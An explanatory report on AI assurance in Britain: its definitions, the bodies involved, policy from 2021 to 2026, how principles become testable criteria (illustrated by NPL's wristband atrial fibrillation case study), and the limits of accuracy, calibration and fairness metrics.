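# Assurance Frameworks for Trustworthy AI: Principles, Metrics and Their Use in UK Policy

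## What AI assurance is and who carries it out in Britain

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system deserves trust, and communicating the result to the people who must rely on it. In Britain, companies, public laboratories, standards bodies and regulators share this work. British governments have encouraged it since 2021, partly to manage the risks of AI under existing law and partly to develop an industry that could sell its services abroad.

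A hospital deciding whether to buy software that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays cannot inspect the product itself. The vendor keeps the model and its training images confidential, and disclosure would be of limited help because the model consists of millions of numbers that no radiologist could read as a set of rules. The hospital therefore depends on evidence that other people produce. It needs the vendor to tell it what the software is for, whose X-rays were used in training, and how often the software missed cancers or raised false alarms in trials. It would like someone with no stake in the sale to repeat those trials. It has to check with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, that the vendor may lawfully sell the product for this use. Its own radiologists have to test the software on images from the hospital's scanners.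 Someone must also be responsible for what happens when the vendor updates the software.

### Measure, evaluate, communicate

The standard British definition comes from *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led policy on AI assurance until the summer of 2026. DSIT took the term "assurance" from accountancy and divided the work into three steps: measure, evaluate and communicate.

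Measuring means gathering data on how a system works and documents on its design and management. Suppose the vendor ran its software on 1,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with cancer. The software marked 450 of the 500 patients with cancer and 25 of the 500 healthy patients. It caught 90% of cancers and raised a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients, and about 95% of the X-rays it marked showed cancer.

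Evaluation means judging what such figures imply for risk and for a decision. If one in a hundred of the hospital's own patients has cancer, then among 10,000 X-rays the software will mark 90 of the 100 cancers and also 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so only about 15% of its marks will be right. The software's two error rates are the same as in the trial, but the mix of patients is different. The detection rate is also uncertain because the trial included only 500 cancers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 92%. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, writes that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the user's own setting. Whether 495 false alarms are tolerable depends on how many radiologists the hospital has and how well they do without the software.

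Communicating means giving the findings to the people who need them, in a report, a dashboard, a public statement or eventually a certificate. The hospital's board needs a recommendation that states its limits, while a radiologist needs to know which kinds of image the software handles badly.

### Trust, trustworthiness and who does the checking

Trustworthiness means the properties that justify relying on a system for a stated purpose. Trust is the confidence people place in it, which can easily differ from what the system merits. Radiologists may defer to a poor tool from a famous vendor, or ignore a good one after a single memorable mistake. DSIT's aim is "justified trust", where confidence matches the evidence. Research for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) suggests that the public would rarely look at that evidence directly. In focus groups, members of the public judged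 technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. The groups had only 35 participants, but the finding is believable, and it gives the organisations that issue certification marks a heavy responsibility.

In first-party assurance, the developer examines its own product. The X-ray vendor has full access to its model and data, but also the strongest motive to find a favourable result. In second-party assurance, a customer does the checking. The hospital might run the software on old X-rays with known diagnoses before it signs a contract. It has good reason to want an accurate assessment, but it sees only the software's inputs and outputs. In third-party assurance, the assessor is an organisation independent of both developer and user, though the vendor often pays for the assessment and decides what the assessor may see. DSIT listed limited access to information about new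 models as one obstacle to increasing the supply of third-party services.

Some kinds of AI assurance can be done without an outside body. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's advisory body on data and AI, distinguished compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, while risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do. CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance, because risk assurance depends more on judgement and knowledge of the setting. An outside body is the right one to confirm that the X-ray software meets a published requirement, for example, but the hospital's own staff are better placed to ask what will happen when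 the software and the junior doctor disagree during a night shift.

### A standard, a test, an audit, a certificate and an accreditation

Vendors and buyers often use these five words as if they were interchangeable. For the hospital they refer to quite different things.

A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or terms. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Having a copy does not mean the vendor follows it. A test, such as the run of 1,000 X-rays, tries out the product itself and produces a result under stated conditions.

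An auditor compares data, records and practices with a law, a policy or a standard. For example, an auditor could ask whether the vendor kept its test images apart from its training images. If it did not, the 90% is inflated, and repeating the test on the same images would give the same figure. However, CDEI complained in 2021 that people used "audit" loosely for both of its families of assurance. A "bias audit", which looks for unfair differences in how a system treats groups, can be an open-ended investigation with no pass mark.

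A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. The hospital should check which of these the certificate covers. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the vendor manages AI, so a vendor could hold one while selling software that misses a third of cancers. Accreditation confirms that an organisation which certifies, tests or inspects is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the sole national accreditation body, grants it. UKAS would assess the organisation that tested the X-ray software but would not assess the software itself.

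Government policy is that anyone seeking third-party conformity assessment should use a UKAS-accredited body. Conformity assessment means showing by testing, inspection or certification that stated requirements are met. Firms that sell "assurance as a service", such as consultancies that help a client build its governance, cannot obtain this accreditation because DSIT saw a conflict of interest. Some reputable advisers the hospital meets may therefore be unaccredited.

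The UK government's 2024 guide overstates the need for standards when it claims that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The claim fits poorly with the rest of the guide, which lists risk and impact assessments as assurance techniques, even though an organisation can carry them out using its own questionnaire. CDEI's earlier position is easier to defend. It held that compliance assurance needs clear standards, while in risk assurance they mainly provide a common language.

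### Why AI is harder to assure than ordinary software

Engineers often cannot trace, correct and retest faults in AI systems as they can in ordinary software. Ordinary software is not easy to assure either, and large programs ship with faults, but an engineer who finds a fault in a payroll program can usually trace it to particular lines, correct them and rerun the failed case.

Developers write the training procedure, but a model learns its behaviour from data. For a model that detects cancer in scans, nobody has written a specification of what a tumour looks like in pixels, so an assessor has no such document to check the model against. The data can also be faulty. If most of the cancer images in the training set came from one make of scanner, the model may respond to traces of that scanner and score well until it is used in a hospital with different equipment. DSIT therefore included four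 things in the scope of assurance: the training data, the model, the system built around the model, and the wider setting in which people use it. GPT-4 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system, and a hospital that buys a system provides the setting itself.

The outputs are also probabilistic. X-ray software typically computes a score for each image, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it raises a mark. A lower threshold catches more cancers but produces more false alarms. Somebody has to choose and defend this trade-off, because there is no correct setting for an assessor to verify. Systems that generate text add a further difficulty, since they can give different answers to the same question.

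One missed cancer therefore does not prove the software defective, the way one wrong salary would for the payroll program. Assessors have to judge the software by its error rate over many cases, and an average can hide poor detection in a small group. A detection rate of about 90% could mean 92% for most cancer patients and 70% for the other tenth. The vendor's trial would contain only 50 cancers from that smaller group, so the estimate for them would be imprecise, somewhere between 56% and 81%. The hospital would need a different trial to find out whether the software fails these patients.

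An AI system's performance can also change after release. A vendor may retrain its model on new data, and evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one. Even an unchanged model can perform worse as scanners, patients and clinical habits change. A recent test report may therefore already be out of date, so some of the assurance work has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

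General-purpose models pose a problem that the X-ray software does not, because there is no list of uses to test them against. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the most advanced AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task.

### British policy from 2021 to 2024, and the government now in office

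CDEI began Britain's effort to develop AI assurance. In December 2021, some months after its work on types of assurance, it published a roadmap towards an "effective AI assurance ecosystem". By this it meant a market of assurance providers, supported by standards and a recognised profession, that would give buyers and regulators the evidence they lacked. CDEI later became DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

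In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which has shaped British AI policy since. It proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own sectors, with no general AI law or dedicated AI regulator. The government argued that risk depends on context, since an image classifier's error can do more harm in a cancer clinic than in a waste-sorting plant. Assurance is central to this approach because the principles state outcomes but no statute prescribes how to demonstrate them, which leaves that task to techniques and standards.

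The approach leaves companies with much to work out. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT's 2024 market report, only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing regulations. A sector can also have more than one regulator. Ministers sent 19 versions of the letter in the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), and the X-ray software could concern three of the recipients: the MHRA; the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals; and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and technologies.

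DSIT's guide followed in February 2024. It introduces assurance to industry and regulators and creates no duties. It illustrates assurance techniques with short examples involving unnamed firms, including a waste collector, a bank and an online education platform, but gives no measured results. The guide is therefore better evidence of what the government meant by assurance than of whether assurance works.

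After taking office in July 2024, the Labour government said it intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. In September 2025, DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the market in independent assurance providers. Britain still had no single AI statute a year later, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), though a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient".

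The current Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026 and scrapped DSIT on his first day (Times Higher Education, *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, and responsibility for AI strategy moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The business department took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure, but in September a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

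The reorganisation left assurance policy without a named department, at least at first. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, did not assign it to one. That same summer, DSIT had launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to develop an assurance profession. Penketh wrote for BCS, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, that the institute was awaiting confirmation of which department the consortium would come under.

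### The bodies and their jobs

Most of the organisations that sell or perform AI assurance in Britain are private. DSIT estimated in its market report that 524 firms supplied it in 2024. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms. Another 182 were diversified firms such as large consultancies, 84 were assurance specialists, and 33 did the work in-house for AI they had adopted.

The public bodies mostly work on the methods and skills behind AI assurance rather than assessing products themselves. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, opened a call for evidence in September 2026 to help decide which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first, so some basic methods are still being developed. UKAS is developing skills frameworks for the people who assess AI. AISI does test models directly, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026),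 in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share them and that supporting the wider assurance market is outside its current remit.

| Body | Job in AI assurance |
|---|---|
| DSIT (abolished July 2026) | Led assurance policy and published the 2024 guide and 2025 roadmap; other departments have taken over its functions |
| British Standards Institution (BSI) | National standards body; represents Britain in international standards work and also sells certification |
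| NPL | Develops methods for measuring AI systems and the uncertainty in the results |
| UKAS | Accredits the bodies that certify, test and inspect |
| AISI | Tests advanced models for government |
| AI Standards Hub | Helps organisations find, use and contribute to AI standards; the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and NPL lead it |
| Regulators, such as the MHRA and the Information Commissioner's Office | Interpret the principles in their own fields and check compliance with the law |
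| Private providers | Carry out tests, audits and assessments, and sell tools and advice |

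## How a principle becomes a criterion that can be tested

Regulators, laboratories and private assessors in Britain share a starting point, the five principles that the UK government set out in its 2023 white paper:

- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and should be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that matches the risk.
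- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility at every stage.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest a decision that harms them or puts them at material risk of harm. The government created no new rights to go with this principle.

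No one can test a product directly against the five principles. To test whether its X-ray software is fair, a hospital needs a criterion, meaning a specific requirement that the software can meet or fail, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in women and at least 85% in men. CDEI acknowledged this gap in June 2023, when it launched a portfolio of case studies on assurance techniques. CDEI matched the techniques to the five principles, so a company can look up methods relevant to fairness, but the portfolio does not specify what result would be good enough.

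The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023), a research centre at Cambridge, objected that the government had neither articulated the principles clearly nor given them a legal basis, and asked for legislation to do both. The government answered that fairness means different things in lending and in recruitment, so each regulator should define it for its own field. It expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles later on, unless monitoring showed that this was unnecessary. A law that required every AI system to be fair would bind companies, but somebody would still have to decide what a given system must do to count as fair.

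### Four lists of principles, and some words that change meaning

The government based its five principles on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. British assessors also use a list of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NPL has its own, longer list. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) sort fifteen principles into three groups in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Technical principles concern how well the system works, social principles concern the people and institutions around it, and socio-technical principles fall in between. Levene and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the groups are often unclear.

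The table matches the lists' headings roughly by subject. A dash means that a list has no separate heading for that subject. The OECD's headings are those in use when NPL published its list in April 2024.

| UK white paper | OECD | NIST | NPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Technical: generalisability, reliability, resilience, robustness, security |
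| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Socio-technical: explainability, interpretability. Social: transparency |
| Fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Socio-technical: algorithmic fairness. Social: fairness |
| Accountability and governance | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Social: accountability |
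| Contestability and redress | – | – | – |
| – | – | Privacy-enhanced | Socio-technical: privacy |
| – | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | – | Social: beneficence |
| – | – | – | Socio-technical: autonomy and human involvement. Social: alignment with human values |

Only the British list has a heading for contestability. It has none for privacy, because the government dealt with data protection law under fairness.

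The headings are similar, but their meanings differ, most of all for explainability. Levene and colleagues use "explainability" for why a system produced a particular output and "interpretability" for how the model works internally. NIST uses the two terms the other way round. If the hospital's contract requires the X-ray software to be "explainable", a vendor that follows NIST could supply a description of how the model works, while a vendor that follows NPL could supply an image showing the patch of lung that raised the score. Usage also varies within NPL. Levene and colleagues treat transparency as a broad idea that includes explainability, whereas Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat transparency as one aspect of explainability.

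Robustness has a similar problem, because NIST and NPL define it differently. NIST treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as the same property, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. NPL uses "generalisability" to mean accuracy on new data and "robustness" to mean good performance under difficult conditions, such as noisy inputs. X-ray software could do well on new patients but badly on slightly blurred images, so a buyer who reads "robust" in a vendor's brochure should ask which of these the vendor tested.

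The UK government uses "accountability" to mean an expectation that organisations will take suitable measures to keep their systems working properly, while Levene and colleagues use it to mean that it is clear who is responsible for a system's outputs. A company could meet either definition without meeting the other.

Levene and colleagues recommend that everyone adopt the definitions in the international standard on AI terminology. That would help, but buyers do not have to wait for it. They can write a contract requirement such as "the software must outline the region of the image that raised the score", which means the same under every framework.

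### The NPL life cycle

NPL's framework describes how to turn a principle into something testable more fully than the other two frameworks alongside Britain's five principles. Its Trustworthy and Safe AI Life Cycle has three layers and covers a system from first idea to retirement.

In the risk-analysis layer, the team building a system asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The output is a risk register, a controlled document that lists possible adverse events and records what the team decided to do about each. For the method, Levene and colleagues chose NIST's AI Risk Management Framework over British, European and international alternatives because it is general, detailed and flexible. It is a voluntary framework, which NIST is now revising, and it divides the work into four functions:

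- Govern: the organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for AI risks. This applies to all its systems at once.
- Map: the team establishes what a particular system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: the team chooses ways to assess and track those risks, and later checks whether the chosen ways are working.
- Manage: the team decides which risks to deal with first, assigns people and money to them, and plans how to respond if something goes wrong.

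Once governance is in place, a team can carry out the other functions in any order and should return to them repeatedly. NIST does not prescribe which tests to run or which controls to apply, so a team can work through all four functions and still have to devise its own criteria.

The software-engineering layer produces the AI system itself through two linked cycles. Engineers design, develop and deploy the system in one cycle, and test, evaluate, verify and validate it in the other. Some of the tests are specific to AI. For instance, engineers can rotate an image and check that the system still puts it in the same class, without needing to know the correct class.

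Much of the translation from principle to criterion happens between validation and verification. Adel and colleagues give the example of a clinician who needs a system to reach a certain level of accuracy. This is a user requirement, and validation tests whether the system meets it. The clinician may also want an explanation with each result. The engineers choose how to produce one, which gives them a functional requirement, and verification tests whether the software produces the explanation as specified. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the engineers built exactly what they planned and the clinician finds it useless.

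In the measurement layer, the team selects the principles relevant to the application and chooses a metric for each. Levene and colleagues describe the output as an AI system "constrained by" those metrics. In practice, the team should not release the system until it is trustworthy enough. If a score is poor, the team returns to the design or the register.

Putting risk first helps because the register gives a team grounds for choosing among principles. Without it, a team that began with fifteen principles would probably end up measuring whatever was easiest. Levene and colleagues presented the life cycle as a high-level framework with many gaps, and said the next step was to try it on a real use.

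### A wrist device and its risk register

*Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices* (Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson, 2025) takes that step for a hypothetical product. Atrial fibrillation causes episodes of rapid, irregular heartbeat. About one in 45 people in Britain have it, it contributes to a fifth of strokes, and perhaps half a million people have it without knowing. Doctors diagnose it with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Because the episodes come and go, a patient may need to wear an ECG monitor for days, and monitoring everyone for long enough might overwhelm the NHS.

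The imagined product is a wristband that patients wear while they wait for an ECG. It shines light into the skin and measures changes in the blood beneath, a technique called photoplethysmography. A machine-learning model classifies segments of the signal, typically 30 seconds each. The doctor receives an estimate of how likely the patient is to have the condition, a confidence level, and an estimate of how long the ECG recording needs to be. The hospital uses this information to decide who goes first.

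To find the risks, the NPL team held one-hour interviews with specialists from universities, industry and the NHS. In the first half, interviewers described the device and asked an open question about what could go wrong. In the second half, the specialists read a set of questions on eight subjects, including bias, security, privacy and the difficulty a clinician might have in acting on the output. The team adapted most of these from NIST and added the eighth subject, uncertainty in the model's predictions, because it thought developers often overlook it.

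The team then combined the answers in a register with seven main columns: the risk, its cause, who or what it affects, severity, likelihood, how to monitor it and how to mitigate it. Severity runs from 1 (negligible) through minor, moderate and major to 5 (catastrophic). Likelihood runs from 1 (rare) through unlikely, possible and likely to 5 (almost certain). Multiplying the two gives a score out of 25, which falls into the low (up to 6), middle (7 to 12) or high (13 and over) band.

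The draft register has 57 entries. Two of them show why a team should talk to people who know the field, because a software engineer working from a list of principles would be unlikely to think of either. One is that a patient might lend the wristband to somebody else or put it on the cat (severity 3, likelihood 3, score 9). The other is that very fit people's heart rates rise and fall with their breathing, which the device could mistake for the condition (score 12).

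The scores deserve less confidence because they are expert judgements and because multiplying them treats very different risks as equal. A catastrophic but rare event scores 5, the same as a negligible one that is almost certain, and both fall in the low band. A hospital would want to review any risk with a severity of 5, whatever its total score.

One risk is that patients may become anxious if the device suggests a heart problem that the doctor then rules out. The team showed what each NIST function contributes to addressing it. Under "govern", the team found the relevant guidance, such as international principles on transparency for medical devices, along with NPL's own policies. Under "map", it examined the clinical setting and concluded that the system would have to explain its results. Under "measure", it proposed techniques that show which features of the signal led to a result. Under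 "manage", it added regular surveys to check whether people understood the device's reports. The surveys look like the better test here, since a technically sound explanation can still frighten the person reading it.

### One risk, from cause to criterion

The sensors use green light. Darker skin contains more melanin and reflects less of that light, so the model receives a weaker signal. Developers also have fewer recordings from people with darker skin to train on, which may make the problem worse. As a result, the model could miss irregular rhythms in these patients and leave them further back in the queue. Alsuleman and colleagues have two entries for this risk, one mainly about the sensor and the other also about the training data. They gave each a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4, and the resulting score of 12 is at the top of the middle band.

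To mitigate the risk, they suggest using infrared light, which penetrates darker skin better, and adding more recordings from darker-skinned patients to the training set. They also want the device to report its uncertainty so that a doctor can see when the signal was poor. To monitor the risk, they want the team to measure bias between groups during training, testing and use. They link the risk to two principles, reliability and fairness. Fairness here mainly means that the device works for every group of patients.

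The metric follows fairly directly. The team splits its test data by skin tone and compares the model's performance on each part. Alsuleman and colleagues reproduce Aston's results from doing this for a different task, detecting high blood pressure from the same kind of signal, using a six-point scale of skin types. Accuracy varied by skin type. A model trained on all six types did better on types 2 to 6 than one trained only on the lightest, even though the full training set still had too few people with darker skin.

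A metric needs a pass mark before it can serve as a criterion. The interviewers' template for the register included a question about whether there was an acceptable threshold, but neither of the skin-tone entries has one. An assessor could test a criterion such as "For each of the six skin types, the device must flag at least 90% of the patients in whom an ECG later finds atrial fibrillation", but it would also need to state a sample size. If the device flagged 45 of 50 such patients with one skin type, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so the assessor could not be very confident that the device had passed.

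### What a narrower purpose removes

Alsuleman and colleagues defined the wristband as a tool for prioritising patients on a waiting list, not for diagnosing them, partly because British guidelines require an ECG for diagnosis. They report that this choice removed some of the most severe risks, including misdiagnosis. If the device raises a false alarm, the patient has an ECG that finds nothing. Nobody prescribes blood thinners, which can cause bleeding in the brain, based on the wristband alone. Several entries in the register have a severity of only 3 for this reason.

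The most useful lesson of the case study is probably that a developer can often make a system easier to assure by claiming less for it. This takes little effort. A narrow claim also makes the criteria easier to write, because the team knows which decision the output will inform.

However, the gain is smaller than it appears. The team gave a severity of 5 and a score of 15 to the risk that the device ranks patients by their heart signal alone and so delays someone who is at high risk for other reasons. It gave a score of 16 to the risk that doctors, thinking about atrial fibrillation, overlook a more serious illness that is causing the irregular beat. A patient at the bottom of a long list may have a stroke before the ECG, much like a patient wrongly given the all-clear. The purpose also stays narrow only if hospitals keep to it. If a busy clinic began to cancel ECGs for patients with low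 scores, the wristband would in effect be diagnosing them, and the developer's register would no longer describe the risks.

### How far the case study went

Alsuleman and colleagues state that they discussed the engineering and measurement layers but did not have time to carry them out. No one built the device, trained a model for it or calculated a metric on its output. The study is therefore decent evidence that interviews and a register can identify specific risks and suitable metrics, but it provides no evidence that following the life cycle leads to a safer product. Testing that would require a comparison between real projects that follow it and ones that do not.

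The discussion of measurement exposed a gap in the methods for checking reliability. The model gives a probability for each 30-second stretch of signal, and there are established ways to check whether such probabilities are reliable. But the doctor needs a judgement about the patient, built up from thousands of stretches, and the team knew of no specific method for checking that. The problem is common in AI assurance, where the best-developed metrics apply to the model but the harm depends on what people do with the whole system. In March 2026, Hoffmann reported in *Getting the Measure of AI* that experts convened by NPL wanted to move from measuring models to measuring effects in the real world. Hoffmann, who heads NPL's data science and AI department, also wrote that organisations were still unclear about how to choose the right metrics.

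### When principles conflict, and who sets the threshold

A team that works out criteria for several principles may be unable to satisfy them all. A hospital can publish what the wristband is for and how often it errs without revealing anything about a patient, but transparency conflicts with privacy when it requires access to the records behind the figures. Levene and colleagues oversimplify this relationship by presenting it as a direct trade-off.

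The tension between privacy and fairness is sharper. The UK government points out that, without sensitive personal data, it may be difficult to judge whether an algorithm's outputs are fair. To test the skin-tone criterion, for example, the hospital has to record each patient's skin type and link it to their results, so patients must give up a little privacy before anyone can tell whether the device treats them equally.

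Explainability can also conflict with accuracy. A decision tree sorts cases through simple questions that a doctor can follow. Deep-learning models can be more accurate, especially on complex data, but are much harder to understand. Adel and colleagues advise developers to weigh explainability against accuracy according to what the user requires. If a decision tree caught 85 of every 100 patients with atrial fibrillation and a deep-learning model caught 92, many doctors would reasonably choose the deep-learning model.

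But the 92 might not reflect an ability to detect heart disease. Much of the available training data comes either from patients in intensive care or from healthy people wearing smartwatches. Alsuleman and colleagues warn that a model could learn to tell people lying down from people standing up, and would then look like a good detector of heart disease. A test on data from the same two sources would not reveal the mistake, but an explanation of what the model was responding to might. Explanations are partly a check on accuracy figures, so a team that drops them to gain a few points of accuracy may be unable to tell whether the gain is real.

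NIST says that analysis can show the extent of a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement without saying whose. Adel and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who is a clinician in their example. The UK government expects regulators to decide which principle comes first when two conflict, and to illustrate what compliance looks like. If a regulator has not done so, the developer or the buyer must decide, and two hospitals could hold the same wristband to different standards.

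It is a moral as well as a technical question how much worse a device may perform for darker-skinned patients before a hospital should refuse it, and patients have the most at stake in the answer. The NPL team interviewed developers, hardware inventors, NHS practitioners and clinical researchers, among others, but does not mention patients. A fuller exercise should include them. Alsuleman and colleagues conclude that a team should choose its metrics before development begins. The case for setting thresholds early is even stronger, since a vendor that has already seen its results can pick a number that its product passes.

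### Whether anyone can test accountability

Levene and colleagues write that metrics can put technical and socio-technical principles into practice. They leave out social principles in that passage, presumably because accountability, for example, has no unit of measurement. A sceptic could add that this biases the whole method, because teams will work on whatever has a score and neglect accountability and redress, which matter most to people harmed by a system.

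A criterion can be tested without a metric if an assessor can judge whether the system or its owner has met it. The UK government's examples of evidence that could demonstrate accountability include records of key decisions, impact assessments and, where appropriate, access for auditors. For the wristband, one criterion that an auditor could check quickly is that a named clinician at each hospital approves every software update. For contestability, another could be that each patient's letter explains how to ask for a review of their place in the queue.

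This answers only part of the objection, because such criteria test whether arrangements exist, and a firm can have excellent paperwork that nobody acts on. The named clinician might approve every update without reading it. An auditor could also pick ten known errors and trace who learned of each, what they did and how long it took. It would also help to count how many patients asked for a review and how many of those moved up the queue, although if none asked, they may have been content or may never have read the letter.

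The difficulty extends beyond social principles. Even explainability depends on who is judging, since Adel and colleagues note that one clinician may find an explanation sound while another rejects the same explanation. Some of the broadest social principles, though, are fairly easy to test for a single product. NPL's list defines beneficence as the principle that AI should benefit humanity. For the wristband, Alsuleman and colleagues suggest comparing how many cases staff find per hour of work, with and without the device.

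## Metrics for trustworthiness and what they can show

To test whether a system meets a criterion, an assessor needs a metric, which is a quantity with a stated way of measuring it. The assessor then compares the measurement with the pass mark. Engineers agree on how to measure accuracy, but not on how to measure explainability. Even well-established metrics leave something out, so an assessor who relies on only one can pass a system that serves its users badly.

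### Accuracy, overall and by group

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. A yes-or-no task such as the wristband's has four possible results. A true positive (TP) is a patient with atrial fibrillation whom the device flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is a patient without the condition whom the device flags, and a true negative (TN) is one it does not flag.

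accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

About one person in 45 has atrial fibrillation, so a wristband that never flagged anybody would be about 98% accurate in the general population. For this reason, Adel and colleagues list several other measures besides accuracy. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged patients who have it. A vendor can usually raise one and lower the other by moving the threshold. For example, a wristband that flagged everybody would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 2%.

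To measure accuracy by subgroup, an assessor calculates the same figures separately for groups such as women and men. This can still miss a failure in people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a trial includes 50 patients with atrial fibrillation in each of four categories. The device finds all 50 darker-skinned men and all 50 lighter-skinned women, but only 30 darker-skinned women and 30 lighter-skinned men. Recall is then 80% for women, for men, for darker skin and for lighter skin, so the device appears equally accurate for each group, although it misses 40% of cases among darker-skinned women. Computer scientists call this "fairness gerrymandering", and *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the research group World Privacy Forum, lists it as a pitfall. Assessors can test the combinations too, but each combination contains fewer patients, so the results are less certain.

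### Calibration

The wristband gives the doctor a probability as well as a flag. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted event occurs. For example, of the signal segments to which it gives an 80% chance of atrial fibrillation, 80% should show it. The usual metric for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An assessor groups predictions of similar probability into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of segments that show atrial fibrillation, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

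ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |observed share − average prediction|

Here n is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 segments a probability of about 0.8, and 60 of them show atrial fibrillation. It gives another 300 segments a probability of about 0.1, and 30 of those do. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is (100/400 × 0.2) + (300/400 × 0), or 0.05.

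Two assessors can get different values for expected calibration error (ECE) from the same predictions. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition left the choice of bins ambiguous. It compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right, whereas *TCE* (2023), a paper on testing calibration, compares the predicted probability of a "yes" with the observed share of "yes" cases. A report that gives an ECE should therefore state the version and the bins.

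Errors within a bin can also cancel out. If a bin holds 50 segments with a prediction of 0.7, of which 90% show atrial fibrillation, and 50 with a prediction of 0.9, of which 70% do, its average prediction and observed share are both 0.8. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the model has ranked the two sets backwards. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) observes that researchers still use ECE widely despite several papers arguing against it, and wonders whether it is good enough for most purposes.

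A more serious weakness is that a calibrated model may be useless. If 200 of 1,000 patients on a waiting list have atrial fibrillation, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.2 has an ECE of zero but doesn't help the doctor decide whom to see first. Alsuleman and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring sharpness, which is how close a model's probabilities are to 0 or 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is the average squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not.

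Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model that gives everybody 0.2 scores 0.16. Another model might give 0.8 to 200 patients, 160 of whom have the condition, and 0.05 to the other 800, 40 of whom have it. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.07. The Brier score also has a limitation, which is that it depends on how common the condition is. If only 1% of patients had it, a model that gave everybody 0.01 would score about 0.01, which looks excellent.

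### Three fairness metrics that conflict

A hospital that asks for a fair wristband could mean at least three things, all of which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines:

- Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity: the device flags the same share of each group. In symbols, P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B).
- Equal error rates: the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the same in both groups, and so is the missed-case rate, FN / (FN + TP).
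- Equal predictive value, or predictive parity: a flagged patient is equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to. TP / (TP + FP) is the same in both.

A vendor could satisfy each of these with a poor device. It could equalise selection rates by flagging the right patients in one group and random patients in the other. It could equalise predictive value by missing all but the most obvious cases in one group. Requiring equal error rates rules out both, but a flag can still be much less likely to be correct in one group than in the other.

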